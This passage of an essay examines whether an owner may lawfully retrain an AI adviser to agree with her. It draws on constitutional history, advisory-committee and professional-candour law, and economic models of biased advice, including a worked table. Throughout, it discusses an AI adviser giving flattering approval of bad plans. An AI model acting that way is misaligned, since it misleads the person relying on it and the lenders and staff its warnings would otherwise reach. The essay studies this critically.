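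Morris's side won, and the Constitution's Opinions Clause lets the president "require the Opinion, in writing" of the head of each executive department on subjects relating to that department's duties. He need not ask for an opinion or follow the one he gets. Alexander Hamilton, in *The Federalist*, thought the clause redundant because the power came with the office. James Iredell, who defended the clause at North Carolina's ratifying convention, thought the writing requirement was useful because an officer who had to put his opinion on paper would be more careful with it and would have to answer for it if it was plainly bad.

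The joiner is in a similar position to the president Morris had in mind. She signs for the loan herself and takes the blame if it fails, so it makes sense for her to decide whom to listen to. She would weaken her case if she told the bank that her adviser had approved the plan, because she would then be using the adviser's agreement the way Morris feared a president would use his council's.

### Presidential advisers in court

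Congress has since regulated some of the advice that presidents receive. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups that the president or an agency establishes or uses to obtain advice. These groups must file a charter and, unless an exemption applies, meet in public and open their records. A committee that the president creates must also be fairly balanced in its points of view, and the Act requires precautions so that its advice will not be "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority". These requirements are close to a rule against yes-men, but they apply to formal committees doing public business, and American courts have been reluctant to extend the Act to a president's more personal consultations.

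The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Public Citizen v. United States Department of Justice* (1989). Since 1952 the Justice Department had asked a committee of the American Bar Association, a private body of lawyers, to rate possible federal judges in confidence. Two campaigning groups sued to open up the committee's work. Five justices held that the Federal Advisory Committee Act did not cover the committee, although they admitted that the department "utilized" it in the ordinary sense of that word, which appears in the Act. They could not believe that Congress wanted to require a charter and detailed minutes every time a president asked a civil rights group or his own party for its views. They also wanted to avoid a serious constitutional question about the president's power to nominate judges.

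Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for himself and two colleagues, thought that the Act plainly covered the committee and that applying it there was unconstitutional. The Constitution gives the president alone the power to nominate judges, and Kennedy thought it was enough that the Act would interfere with how the president "obtains information necessary to discharge his duty". Like Charles I, he held that whoever has the power to decide also controls the inquiry that leads to the decision. But he limited this principle to powers that the Constitution expressly gives to the president. He noted that where a power comes only from the general grant of executive authority, the Court has been willing to balance the president's needs against those of Congress.

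Four years later, the dispute was over President Clinton's task force on health care reform. He had appointed his wife, Hillary Rodham Clinton, to chair it, and the other members were cabinet secretaries and senior officials. The task force met in private at least twenty times in April and May 1993. An association of physicians and two other groups argued that these meetings should have been open, because the Act exempts a committee only if all its members are full-time federal officers or employees. In *Association of American Physicians & Surgeons, Inc. v. Clinton* (1993), Judge Silberman conceded that Hillary Clinton's status was not an easy question, but the court treated her as an officer or employee for this purpose. It sent the status of a larger working group back to the trial court. Fletcher (2019) describes the ruling as widening an exception to the Act to protect the president's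 ability to get confidential advice.

In both cases the majority decided by interpreting the statute, so it did not have to rule on how far Congress may go. Both cases also concern the division of power between the president and Congress, which doesn't help a joiner's case. In *Public Citizen*, the Bar Association made an argument closer to hers, that applying the Act to its committee would infringe its members' First Amendment freedoms of association and expression. The Court never reached that argument, and accepting it would have protected the people giving the advice rather than the person receiving it.

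American officials may also demand political loyalty from some of their staff. *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) arose after a newly elected Democratic sheriff in Illinois tried to replace staff appointed by his Republican predecessor. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment generally forbids such dismissals, but it exempted policymaking posts so that elected governments can carry out the policies voters chose. In *Branti v. Finkel* (1980), the Court protected two assistant public defenders who had done their jobs satisfactorily but faced dismissal solely because of their political beliefs. It reasoned that party loyalty has no bearing on how well a lawyer defends a client, but accepted that a governor might reasonably want aides of his own party to write his speeches or explain his views to the press.

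These cases show that the law lets an official demand a shared political commitment from aides. A defender of the joiner might read them more broadly, as letting people demand agreement, but an aide can share a commitment and still disagree. A speechwriter who badly wants the governor to win can still tell him that his tax plan doesn't add up, and is more useful to him for doing so. Likewise, the joiner's adviser could have been trained to take the second workshop as its goal and still have reported that the sales forecast was too high.

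### Warnings to rulers

Writers were warning rulers about flatterers long before anyone argued over privy councils. Around AD 100, the Greek essayist Plutarch addressed "How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend" to a prince named Philopappus. He put much of the blame on the victim, because self-love makes each of us our own greatest flatterer and we welcome others who confirm what we already think. Since open praise is easy to spot, Plutarch spent more time on flatterers who imitate friends, including some who fake frankness by scolding a man for small faults and ignoring the large ones.

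Plutarch's main test for telling a flatterer from a friend was consistency, since a flatterer's tastes change with the company. When Dionysius, the tyrant of Syracuse, took up philosophy, his courtiers filled the palace with dust for drawing geometrical figures, and when he lost interest, so did they. Plutarch wrote that his shadow was better at nodding whenever he nodded, so he had no use for a friend who did the same.

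In chapter 23 of *The Prince*, written around 1513, Niccolò Machiavelli discussed how a prince can guard against flatterers. He argued that the only way is to let people know that the truth won't offend him, but that if everybody may tell him the truth, they will stop respecting him. He therefore advised the prince to choose a few wise men and allow only them to speak freely, and only about what he asks. The prince should ask them about everything, listen patiently and decide by himself. Machiavelli doubted that good advisers could rescue a foolish prince, because getting and using good advice takes prudence.

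Plutarch and Machiavelli both thought it imprudent for a ruler to listen to flatterers, but they advised him to choose his companions better and did not propose taking the choice away from him. The joiner can therefore accept all their warnings and still claim the right to ignore them. But their silence about limits is weak evidence against limits, since someone writing advice for a prince is unlikely to propose restricting him. Parliament in 1642 and Mason in 1787 were just as worried about bad company at court, and they did want to restrict the choice.

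### What a human yes-man keeps

Suppose the joiner hires her cousin to look after the firm's finances. Within a week he learns that she likes to hear yes, so he says it, even though he knows the forecast is too high. He might resign before the winter, have a quiet word with the bookkeeper, or get fed up and tell her. If the bank later sued, a court could make him testify about what he had known. Even if he doesn't owe her a professional duty of candour, as a lawyer would, he still has the judgment he is keeping to himself.

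A retrained adviser keeps no such private dissent, or none that anyone in the office could reach, and it has no warning to give the bookkeeper or the bank. An adviser that has only been instructed to agree is more like the cousin, because it may become candid again once somebody deletes the instructions. A saved copy of the original weights helps only if someone knows it exists and decides to run it.

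Hobbes and Charles I had no reason to think about retraining an adviser. Charles wanted to choose his councillors from a kingdom full of experienced people, and one who displeased him could leave with his opinions unchanged. If a king had been able to keep a councillor but replace his mind, people would have objected on the councillor's behalf. That objection doesn't apply if the adviser is only a thing. But whether or not the adviser has interests, changing its mind also harms everyone it might have warned, including the king when he was more willing to listen.

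The joiner replies that freedom of counsel never depended on the counsellor's independence. Hobbes denied that anyone has a right to be another's counsellor, and he made no exception for people with minds of their own. Charles claimed that every subject was free to take advice from anyone, and a subject could consult an almanac instead. The joiner may work out the loan alone, with no adviser who could resign or testify, and the bank can't complain that she has deprived it of a witness. Other people may benefit from her cousin's ability to speak up, but that doesn't give them a right to make her employ him. If she could have bought an agreeable adviser ready-made, it is hard to see whom she wrongs by having one made.

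The reply works for a private owner deciding about her own money, but it is weaker for people in public office. Charles offered to leave his councillors open to prosecution, and Iredell defended the Opinions Clause partly because officers would have to answer for what they had written. Both assurances assumed that somebody could question the counsellors afterwards. If a minister took advice from a model he had trained to agree with him, an inquiry into a bad decision could question only the minister and perhaps the contractor.

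## Is it true that anyone may lawfully hire a yes-man?

The comparison between an agreeable adviser and an agreeable cousin helps the joiner's case only if she may lawfully hire the cousin, and on the facts so far she may. Friends owe each other no legal duty of frankness, and she could pay him to sit in the office and praise her plans. Management consultants and business coaches don't need a licence in the United States or Britain, so an owner who has already made a decision can usually find someone to write a report supporting it. Elected politicians may even insist on loyalty from their speechwriters and policy aides.

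The general law still applies to these people. A consultant who calls a forecast sound when he believes it is hopeless may have to compensate a client who trusted him and lost money. But that rule helps clients who wanted the truth, so the joiner could hardly complain that her cousin had deceived her if she had told him what to say.

The answer changes if the cousin belongs to a regulated profession. Suppose he is a lawyer, the bank wants the joiner to guarantee the loan personally, and she asks him whether she could lose her house.

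### Lawyers and investment advisers

Rule 2.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which individual states adapt for their own lawyers, now requires the cousin to exercise independent judgment and give candid advice. The rule has hardly changed since 1983, according to Washington State Bar News' *RPC 2.1* (2025). The rule's comment, as it appears in Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-502.1. Advisor*, allows a lawyer to put advice "in as acceptable a form as honesty permits", so he can be kind as long as he doesn't change his conclusion. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *They Don't Call Us "Counselor" For Nothing*, a law firm's note on the rule, adds that he should not withhold advice just because the client will find it unpalatable.

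The duty mainly protects the client, but she does not seem able to waive it. Other Model Rules let the joiner ask her cousin to look only at the guarantee and not the sales forecast, or accept many conflicts of interest in writing. Rule 2.1 has no similar exception for a client who prefers flattery. She may ignore his opinion, dismiss him or do without a lawyer, but while he advises her on the guarantee he has to say what he thinks of it.

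A duty of candour can be difficult to enforce. In 2009 the US Justice Department's ethics office concluded that John Yoo, a former government lawyer, had violated his duty of candid advice in opinions approving harsh interrogation methods. David Margolis, a senior official in the department, overruled the finding of misconduct in 2010. He thought that Yoo had shown poor judgment but that the office had not identified a clear enough standard. If the duty is this hard to apply to a lawyer's written opinions, a regulator would not find it easy to apply to an AI adviser's answers.

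Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, meaning they must put the client's interests first. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reaffirmed and clarified this duty in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019). The law firm Seward & Kissel summarises it as a duty of care and loyalty, which the client cannot waive entirely but can shape by agreement. For example, a client may hire an adviser to look after only one of her accounts. She is also free to buy a bad share she loves, but her adviser may not recommend it just because she would like him to.

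These duties are better explained as protecting professional titles than as paternalism. Clients can seldom judge professional advice, so they rely on the adviser's title, which would be less useful to everyone if some of its holders had agreed to flatter. Similarly, the law lets anyone eat margarine but forbids selling it as butter. The duties can look paternalistic because they protect people who might prefer to do without them, but they leave the client's own choices alone.

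### Auditors

Auditors differ because a company pays for its audit, but investors and lenders often rely on it. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the auditor of a public company owes its ultimate allegiance to creditors, shareholders and the investing public. The auditor's independence exists to protect these people, so the company's managers cannot waive it.

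After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress also restricted what managers may do to an auditor. Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, printed in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7242*, forbids a company's officers and directors from coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing an auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. The rule in the SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* also covers managers who should have known that their actions could make the accounts materially misleading. Only the SEC can enforce the section in civil proceedings.

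Section 303 is the closest existing law comes to a ban on retraining an adviser. Lawyers' and investment advisers' duties bind the person who gives the advice, but Section 303 binds the client and forbids her to interfere with someone else's judgment. It applies to companies that have issued securities to the public, and it protects human accountants, so it does not cover the adviser on the joiner's office computer. If the joiner's bank asked for audited accounts, though, the accountant's professional code would require independence from her, so she could not use her cousin.

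### Balanced committees and how far courts enforce them

*Public Citizen* and the Clinton health care case concerned which groups the Federal Advisory Committee Act covers. Courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce the Act's balance requirement for groups it does cover.

Public-health groups asked the courts to put a public-health representative on each of six committees that advise American trade negotiators. In *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade*, Smith (2008), writing for the federal appeals court in San Francisco, refused because the relevant statutes gave judges no meaningful standard to apply. He borrowed from Judge Silberman, who later wrote the Clinton ruling. Silberman had argued in 1989 that the views a committee might include are "virtually infinite", so choosing among them is a political matter. Smith called his holding narrow and acknowledged that other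 appeals courts had reviewed the balance of committees set up under different laws. The appeals court in Boston was more confident in 2020, writing that fairness, balance and influence "are not foreign to courts", as quoted by Courthouse News.

Even where judges will review a committee, the official who creates it has an advantage, because judges measure its balance against its function, which the official usually defines. In a 1983 case that Smith discusses, campaigners against hunger challenged a presidential survey of government costs. The president wanted business leaders who knew how to manage large organisations, and the courts found no unlawful imbalance given that aim. In a later case, a trial court in Washington dismissed a challenge to an environmental panel that had no scientists from industry. The court found it enough that the members came from a variety of scientific disciplines,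 according to Atlantic Legal Foundation's *ALF Brief Opposes Exclusion of Industry Scientists From Key EPA Advisory Committee*, which opposed the decision.

The Act has had a much harder test since June 2025, when Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the panel that recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Kennedy and his critics each, in effect, accused the other side of wanting yes-men. American Action Forum's *Federal Advisory Committees* reports that he suggested the old panel had been a "rubber stamp" for industry. He began appointing replacements two days later, and medical organisations then accused him of packing the panel with people who shared his views on vaccines.

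In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the trial judge, Murphy (2026), ruled that the new panel probably violated the balance requirement because too few members had relevant expertise. Even on a generous reading, only six of the fifteen appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines, and Kennedy had skipped a selection process that used to take about two years. Because that was enough, Murphy did not decide whether Kennedy had influenced the panel improperly. His ruling therefore doesn't settle whether Kennedy could lawfully appoint fifteen vaccine experts who all agreed with him, which would be closer to a committee of yes-men.

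Retsef Levi, one of the appointees, objected that a judge was not qualified to assess the members' qualifications (*HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers as Lawsuit Challenging Previous Panel Members Drags*, tdefender, 2026). Murphy could answer that he took his standard largely from the panel's own charter and membership plan. But an official can rewrite such documents. Three weeks after the ruling, the CDC changed the appointment process to give the Secretary authority to select the members (*CDC clears path for 2nd vaccine advisory panel overhaul*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

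The government appealed against the order blocking 13 of Kennedy's appointees. At the hearing on 6 October 2026, the appeals court's chief judge said Murphy had not explained why the law authorised that remedy, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The panel had not met since the ruling.

A second case shows how modest the remedy can be. Energy Secretary Chris Wright hand-picked five scientists for a Climate Working Group, whose report questioned the severity of global warming, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). In January 2026 a judge declared that the Act applied to the group. He also accepted that the government had remedied the lack of information by releasing the group's records, according to the Climate Litigation Database's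 *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. By then the group had already advised Wright. The Act covers groups, so it would not have stopped him from consulting one like-minded scientist.

### Britain's special advisers

British ministers may openly hire partisan aides, called special advisers. They are temporary civil servants whom a minister chooses personally, with the prime minister's approval and without open competition. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the civil service code must require integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality, but it need not require objectivity or impartiality from special advisers. They are free to want the minister's party to win and to advise accordingly. They lose the job when the minister leaves office.

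The exemption does not cover honesty. The Civil Service Code forbids special advisers, like other civil servants, to deceive or knowingly mislead ministers. A minister may hire an adviser who sincerely likes all her plans, but an adviser who privately thinks a plan will fail may not tell her that it will work. This is a stricter standard than the joiner's cousin has to meet. It is also hard to enforce, because the minister is responsible for disciplining her own special advisers and is unlikely to complain about one who agrees with her.

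The job of being candid therefore falls mostly to the permanent officials who work alongside the special advisers. Their code requires them to base advice on the evidence and not to ignore inconvenient facts. A special adviser may comment on the officials' advice but may not suppress it or replace it with his own, and under the Ministerial Code, ministers must give it due weight. When a minister wants to spend money in a way that the department's most senior official considers improper, unworkable or poor value, the official must ask for a written direction. The minister can still go ahead, but only by signing that direction, which the government normally publishes.

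The arrangement doesn't guarantee good decisions, since a minister can rely on her friends and barely read what officials send her, but it does preserve the candid advice. A saved copy of the original model could do the same for the joiner if her bookkeeper were free to consult it. If she overwrites the original, she has replaced the candid advice, which the British code forbids a special adviser to do with advice from officials.

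### What a yes-man does not buy

People often take advice partly so that they can cite it later in their defense. In Delaware, where many large American companies are legally based, section 141(e) of the corporation law fully protects a director who relies in good faith on information from the company's staff or on an outside expert. She must reasonably believe that the matter is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care.

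In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court explained that someone suing a director could defeat this defence by showing, for example, that the director did not really rely on the expert, that she relied on the expert in bad faith, or that she carelessly chose the wrong expert. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the same court had refused the protection to directors who approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, based largely on a twenty-minute talk by the chairman. The court held that the talk was not a report they could rely on and that they had not asked enough questions.

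Suppose the joinery firm were a Delaware corporation in which the joiner's brother had invested. If the second workshop failed and he sued, her adviser's approval of the plan would probably not help her much. She knew that the adviser had disagreed until she paid someone to change it, so it would be hard to argue that she relied on it in good faith or selected it with care. The statute might not even cover the adviser, because it refers to advice from officers, employees, board committees and "any other person", and a court could well decide that an AI system is none of these.

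American tax law has a similar test. A taxpayer who cites professional advice to avoid a penalty generally has to show that the adviser was competent, that she gave him accurate information and that she relied on his judgment in good faith. Neither field of law forbids her to consult a flatterer, but she cannot use his advice as an excuse. Wilful blindness and a director's failure of oversight can also create liability of their own.

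### Which role does an AI adviser fill?

The law usually lets people choose whom they consult and attaches duties to particular roles. If the same is true of AI, whether the joiner may have an agreeable adviser depends on the role the adviser fills.

The fact that friends are allowed to flatter gives the joiner only limited support. Many people talk to chatbots as they would to a friend, but legislators have started to regulate artificial friends in ways they do not regulate human ones. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts and to tell users they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was human. The law does not require candour, and it excludes systems that a business uses only for its own operations, so it would not affect the adviser in the workshop.

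Software that reads the firm's accounts is more naturally described as a tool, and some judges have treated AI this way. In February 2026 a magistrate judge in Michigan, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, protected a litigant's work with ChatGPT from disclosure, partly because he regarded such programs as tools, not persons. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida judge allowed a mother to sue over her son's suicide, treating a chatbot app as a product at least where her complaint concerned its design. This classification suits the joiner because, although a manufacturer has duties to make its products safe, a customer who alters her own drill has usually wronged nobody.

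The case for treating an AI adviser as a professional is that it studies one person's circumstances and tells her what to do, and she often cannot check the answer. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that the publisher of a general investment newsletter was not an investment adviser under federal law, in part because he did not tailor his advice to individual clients. An AI adviser that has read the joiner's accounts looks more like an investment adviser than a newsletter. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has argued that conversations with AI deserve the kind of confidentiality that people get from a doctor or a lawyer. It would be strange to grant AI advisers that privilege without any of the duties that go with it.

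So far, lawmakers and judges have mostly kept AI out of the professions. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, although licensed therapists may still use AI for tasks such as administration. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a New York judge refused to extend lawyer-client privilege to a defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude, in part because Claude is not a lawyer. No American statute or ruling yet appears to give a general-purpose AI adviser a professional's duty of candour. Such a duty would also be hard to enforce. A state can suspend a lawyer's licence, but it can't do that to the model on the joiner's computer because the model has no licence, and the only person who could keep it candid is the one who wants it to agree.

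Under current law, the joiner's adviser is closest to an unlicensed consultant, and she may lawfully have one that agrees with her. But she probably doesn't use it only as a consultant. In one afternoon she might ask it about the loan, the wording of the guarantee and a quarrel with her brother. With human advisers, she could ask her flattering cousin about the loan and a lawyer, who has to be candid, about the guarantee. If she retrains a single model to give her pleasing answers about the loan, its answers about the guarantee may change too.

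## Can a reasonable owner want an adviser that agrees?

The joiner may lawfully pay for flattery, but most people would think her foolish to want it. People can have a right to do foolish things, so her being foolish wouldn't settle whether she has the right. It would affect how much the right is worth to her, and whether anyone who took it away could claim to be helping her. Economists and political scientists have found several reasons why a sensible person might prefer an adviser who leans towards her view.

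### Why a biased adviser can be useful

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, found that when advice is costly to obtain and sometimes wrong, a perfectly rational decision-maker should, in certain reasonable circumstances, favour sources that already lean towards what she is inclined to do. He derived this without assuming that biased advice was cheaper or valuable in itself, though people often put the habit down to vanity or laziness.

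The benefit comes from the adviser's rare dissent. Suppose the joiner's cousin has liked all her plans for the past ten years. If he reads the accounts and tells her not to borrow, she will probably stop. Her bookkeeper dislikes all debt and would oppose a sound loan as readily as a bad one, so his objection tells her little. His approval would be surprising, but it wouldn't change her decision because she was going to borrow anyway. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy. She argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of a plan's dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot, and that such warnings matter most to leaders who will have to answer for their mistakes.

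Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, modelled Calvert's idea as a game. A decision-maker picks an adviser, who alone learns how good a project is and then recommends for or against it. Both are also known to like or dislike the project to some degree, whatever its quality. The best adviser is exactly as fond of the project as the decision-maker is. If the joiner would accept a small yearly loss for the pleasure of running two workshops, an adviser who feels the same will recommend the plan whenever the loss is no bigger than that, and advise against it otherwise. An adviser who cared only about profit would talk her out of some workshops she would have been happy with. One who strongly disliked expansion would object so often that she would ignore him.

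The best choice of adviser can change when the decision-maker also has to persuade someone else. In the same model, a politician who needs the approval of a sceptical parliament may do better with an adviser closer to parliament's views, because its members would give less weight to an enthusiast's advice. If the joiner hopes her adviser's approval will impress the bank, she should want the adviser to think more like a banker.

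This is a good argument for a like-minded adviser, but it doesn't justify retraining one to agree. Letterie and Swank's ideal adviser knows the facts, and his recommendation depends on them. Shared aims are useful because they give him no reason to mislead the person he advises. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a leader who can turn to an aligned adviser who knows less or a better-informed one who is more biased and so may not be truthful. The joiner didn't have this problem, because her adviser had read the accounts and nothing suggests that it had an aim of its own. If it gave too little weight to her fondness for the second workshop, she could have told it how large a loss she would accept.

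The economists Che and Kartik argue in "Opinions as Incentives" (2009) that a decision-maker does best with an adviser who disagrees with her at least somewhat, rather than one who honestly agrees, because disagreement gives him a reason to look for evidence that would change her mind. This probably matters less for an AI adviser, which will look for evidence whenever she asks.

### Four advisers and an invented plan

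An invented example shows how much a like-minded adviser differs from a flatterer. Suppose 70% of the plans an owner considers are good. Each good plan gains her 10 and each bad one loses her 20. If she goes ahead with all of them, she makes 1 per plan on average, since 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Now suppose she asks an adviser about each plan and goes ahead only if it approves.

| Adviser | Good plans it approves | Bad plans it approves | Average gain per plan | Chance that an approved plan is good |
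|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1 | 70% (all plans) |
| Candid | 90% | 20% | 5.1 | 91% |
| Like-minded | 100% | 50% | 4.0 | 82% |
| Retrained to agree | 98% | 95% | 1.16 | 71% |
| Always approves | 100% | 100% | 1 | 70% |

Out of every 1,000 plans, 700 are good and 300 are bad. The candid adviser approves 630 good plans and 60 bad ones. The owner gains 6,300 from the good plans and loses 1,200 on the bad ones, for a net gain of 5,100, or 5.1 per plan. The retrained adviser approves 686 good plans and 285 bad ones, so she gains 6,860 and loses 5,700. Her net gain is then 1.16 per plan, barely more than she would make with no adviser or with one that always approves.

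The candid adviser beats the like-minded one here because three plans in ten are bad and the like-minded adviser lets half of those through. Calvert's result appears when more of the owner's plans are good. If 90% are good, she makes 7 per plan without advice, 7.7 with the candid adviser and 8 with the like-minded one. The candid adviser still rejects a tenth of good plans, and with so many good plans, she loses more from those rejections than she saves from its catching more of the bad ones. On these figures, the like-minded adviser is the better choice once more than about 86% of plans are good. Above about 94%, she should ignore the candid adviser's objections, because most of the plans it rejects would have succeeded.

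Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, explains why a reasonable person might want a like-minded adviser. Someone strongly inclined towards one course needs strong evidence to change her mind, so she has little use for an adviser who recommends the alternative on slight grounds. But a like-minded adviser mostly agrees with her, so his advice tends to reinforce what she already believed, and if information is costly, the resulting bias can become permanent.

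Calvert's argument therefore applies to an owner whose confidence is justified. If the joiner feels 90% sure because she has wanted a second workshop for years, and the true chance is 70%, the candid adviser is still worth more to her. She can't easily tell whether her own confidence is justified, which is one reason people consult advisers.

The retrained adviser doesn't become more useful as the owner's plans improve. It objects even more rarely than the like-minded one, but its objections are weak evidence that a plan is bad. If 90% of her plans are good, it would reject 18 good plans and 5 bad ones in every 1,000, so she should ignore its objections and would have paid the contractor for nothing. Dissent is decisive only if the adviser would seldom object to a good plan and often object to a bad one. The cousin who finally tells the joiner not to borrow is convincing because something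 in the accounts changed his mind. Retraining makes the adviser much less likely to change its mind in response to the accounts.

### The owner who remembers and the owner who forgets

The owner in the example should give a plan a 70% chance of being good before she asks the adviser. If the retrained adviser approves it, she should raise her estimate to about 71%, because 686 of the 971 plans it approves are good. If she still takes its approval as candid, she will raise her estimate to about 91%.

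An owner who has retrained her adviser to be agreeable can't get honest reassurance from it. She learns almost nothing from its praise if she remembers the retraining and allows for it, and the praise misleads her if she forgets.

Forgetting doesn't always lead to a worse decision. A plan in the example is worth trying if its chance of success is above two-thirds, so she would go ahead at either 71% or 91%. But suppose she could also buy insurance for 2 that would halve her loss if the plan failed. At 71%, the insurance would save her about 2.9 on average, so she should buy it. At 91%, it seems to save her only about 0.9, so she turns it down.

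The harm is greater when the plan is one she would otherwise have rejected. Suppose only half of her plans are good. With no adviser, she would turn them all down and lose nothing. The retrained adviser approves nearly all of them, and if she takes each approval as candid, she will think the plan has an 82% chance of success. She then goes ahead and loses 4.6 per plan on average. An owner who remembered the retraining would put the chance at about 51% and turn the plan down.

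The joiner may forget the retraining, even though she paid a contractor to do it. She would remember it the next morning, but a year later, when the adviser gives her a well-argued case for buying a van, she has to recall that its arguments may be no better than the ones it gave for the loan. She also has a motive to forget. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of research on people who turn down useful information, lists forgetting as one way they do it, since people may avoid rehearsing bad news until it fades. In experiments by Shu and Gino that the review describes, participants who had cheated at a task recalled less of a moral code they had read, even when the researchers paid them to remember it accurately.

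People also tend to heed those who tell them what they would like to believe and ignore those who don't, according to *People only pay attention to new information when they want to* (2021), a report on research in the *Journal of the European Economic Association*. As a result, like-minded people make one another more biased when they exchange beliefs. An owner who only half remembers the retraining could easily use it to discount answers that annoy her, then forget it when the adviser praises her. Experiments would be needed to show how far real users discount flattery, but she would be unwise to rely on her memory.

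### If comfort is the point

The joiner may object that all of this treats her adviser as a source of information. Perhaps she wants it for comfort or encouragement, as a runner may want a friend at the roadside to shout that she is nearly there. The shout may still help, even though the runner knows her friend would say it whether or not it was true.

Economists have taken this kind of wish seriously. In *Self-confidence and personal motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2002) argue that confidence in one's abilities generally increases motivation, which makes it valuable to people with imperfect willpower. Someone who procrastinates gives too little weight to distant rewards. If she also doubts her ability, the work seems less likely to succeed, and she is even more tempted to delay it. Some overconfidence can offset the procrastination. In a working-paper version, *Self-Confidence*, they describe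 people building up the self-esteem of their "future selves" for this reason, and warn that this risks overconfidence.

In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) argue that a little optimism is usually worth having. People enjoy looking forward to good things, so an optimist is happier now, although her decisions will tend to be worse. For a small error in her beliefs, the pleasure is roughly proportional to the error, while the harm from worse decisions is roughly proportional to the square of the error. Halving the error therefore halves the pleasure but cuts the harm to a quarter, so if the error is small enough, the pleasure outweighs the harm.

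People do seem to act on such motives. Golman and colleagues count someone as actively avoiding information if she knows it exists and would decline it even if it were free. Investors, for example, log in to their accounts less often after the market has fallen. The review also describes an experiment in which groups of five German managers considered whether a hypothetical firm should relocate and could ask for more arguments on each side. All the groups asked for more arguments supporting the majority's view than opposing it, and the imbalance was greatest when everyone already agreed. Golman and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance is often harmful, but they don't consider it simply irrational. They hold that the pleasure or pain people get from their beliefs is a "legitimate ingredient in their welfare".

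The review also contains some evidence that people can work better without some information. Huck, Szech and Wenner gave participants a tedious task that paid half of them one euro per item and the other half ten cents. Of those who could choose whether to learn their rate before starting, 31.6% preferred not to. They did as well as people who knew they had the high rate, and significantly better than people who knew they had the low one. In Greece, students who learned they had scored poorly compared with their peers did 0.3 standard deviations worse when they retook a national exam than similar students in years when nobody saw the scores.

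It isn't silly for an owner to want comfort or motivation, but it is less clear that she needs an adviser that approves of bad plans. The workers who didn't learn their pay rate were uninformed, but no one had told those on ten cents that they were earning a euro. They had also already agreed to take part, whereas the joiner is still asking whether to take the loan. If she finds the warnings hard to bear, she could stop asking about the loan, or tell the adviser not to mention it unless she does. She would then know that she had no current advice on it. Doctors and philosophers who defend a patient's right not to know defend something similar.

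Bénabou and Tirole's argument also concerns self-confidence, which a candid adviser can often supply. It can tell the joiner that her work is excellent and that her customers come back, if both are true, and still tell her that the sales forecast is too high. *Self-Confidence and Social Interactions*, by the same economists, considers encouragement from someone well informed, such as a manager who knows more about the task than the worker does. Such encouragement is persuasive partly because the manager might have withheld it. The joiner has paid to make sure that her adviser won't withhold praise, so its praise can persuade her only if she overlooks what she paid for.

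Brunnermeier and Parker's case is strongest for a small bias, and the size of the owner's bias depends on whether she remembers the retraining. If she remembers it, she has little or no bias, and gets little pleasure from the retraining unless she enjoys praise she doesn't believe. If she forgets, she gets plenty of pleasure, but she believes 91% when the truth is 71%, and may turn down insurance or accept plans no better than a coin toss. Comfort can also wear off. Golman and colleagues describe a study of bowel surgery patients in which those whose operation might later be reversed grew steadily less happy, while those who knew theirs was permanent adapted to it. The study wasn't about avoiding information, but it gives some reason to doubt that holding on to hope is always kinder.

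An agreeable adviser makes most sense when no important decision depends on its advice. Once the joiner has signed for the loan and can't get out of it, hearing every evening that the workshop will succeed may motivate her to look for customers. But she will still face new decisions, such as whether to cut her own pay before the winter, and for those she would want the candid adviser back. A reasonable owner might keep one adviser of each kind, which is sensible if she remembers to take her decisions to the candid one. But that gives her little reason to retrain the only adviser she has.

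### Yes-men nobody asked for

The joiner at least decided that she wanted agreement. In many workplaces nobody decides this, and employees agree with the boss anyway. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains why this can happen even when the boss would prefer the truth. Suppose a manager asks a worker to investigate something and has no objective measure of how well he did it. She has to judge his report partly by comparing it with her own opinion. If his pay depends on that judgment, he does better by reporting something close to what he thinks she believes. The incentive meant to make him work hard therefore also gives him a reason to conform.

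In Prendergast's model, a firm may therefore do best to give up incentive pay and accept less effort in return for honesty. Two replies to the paper suggest that the problem is less serious. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real trouble is in government. That may be true of markets over time, but the joiner took advice in the hope of avoiding bankruptcy. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a well-designed contract can make the worker both work hard and report truthfully. This suggests that the fault lies in how firms reward advice, and that firms can sometimes correct it.

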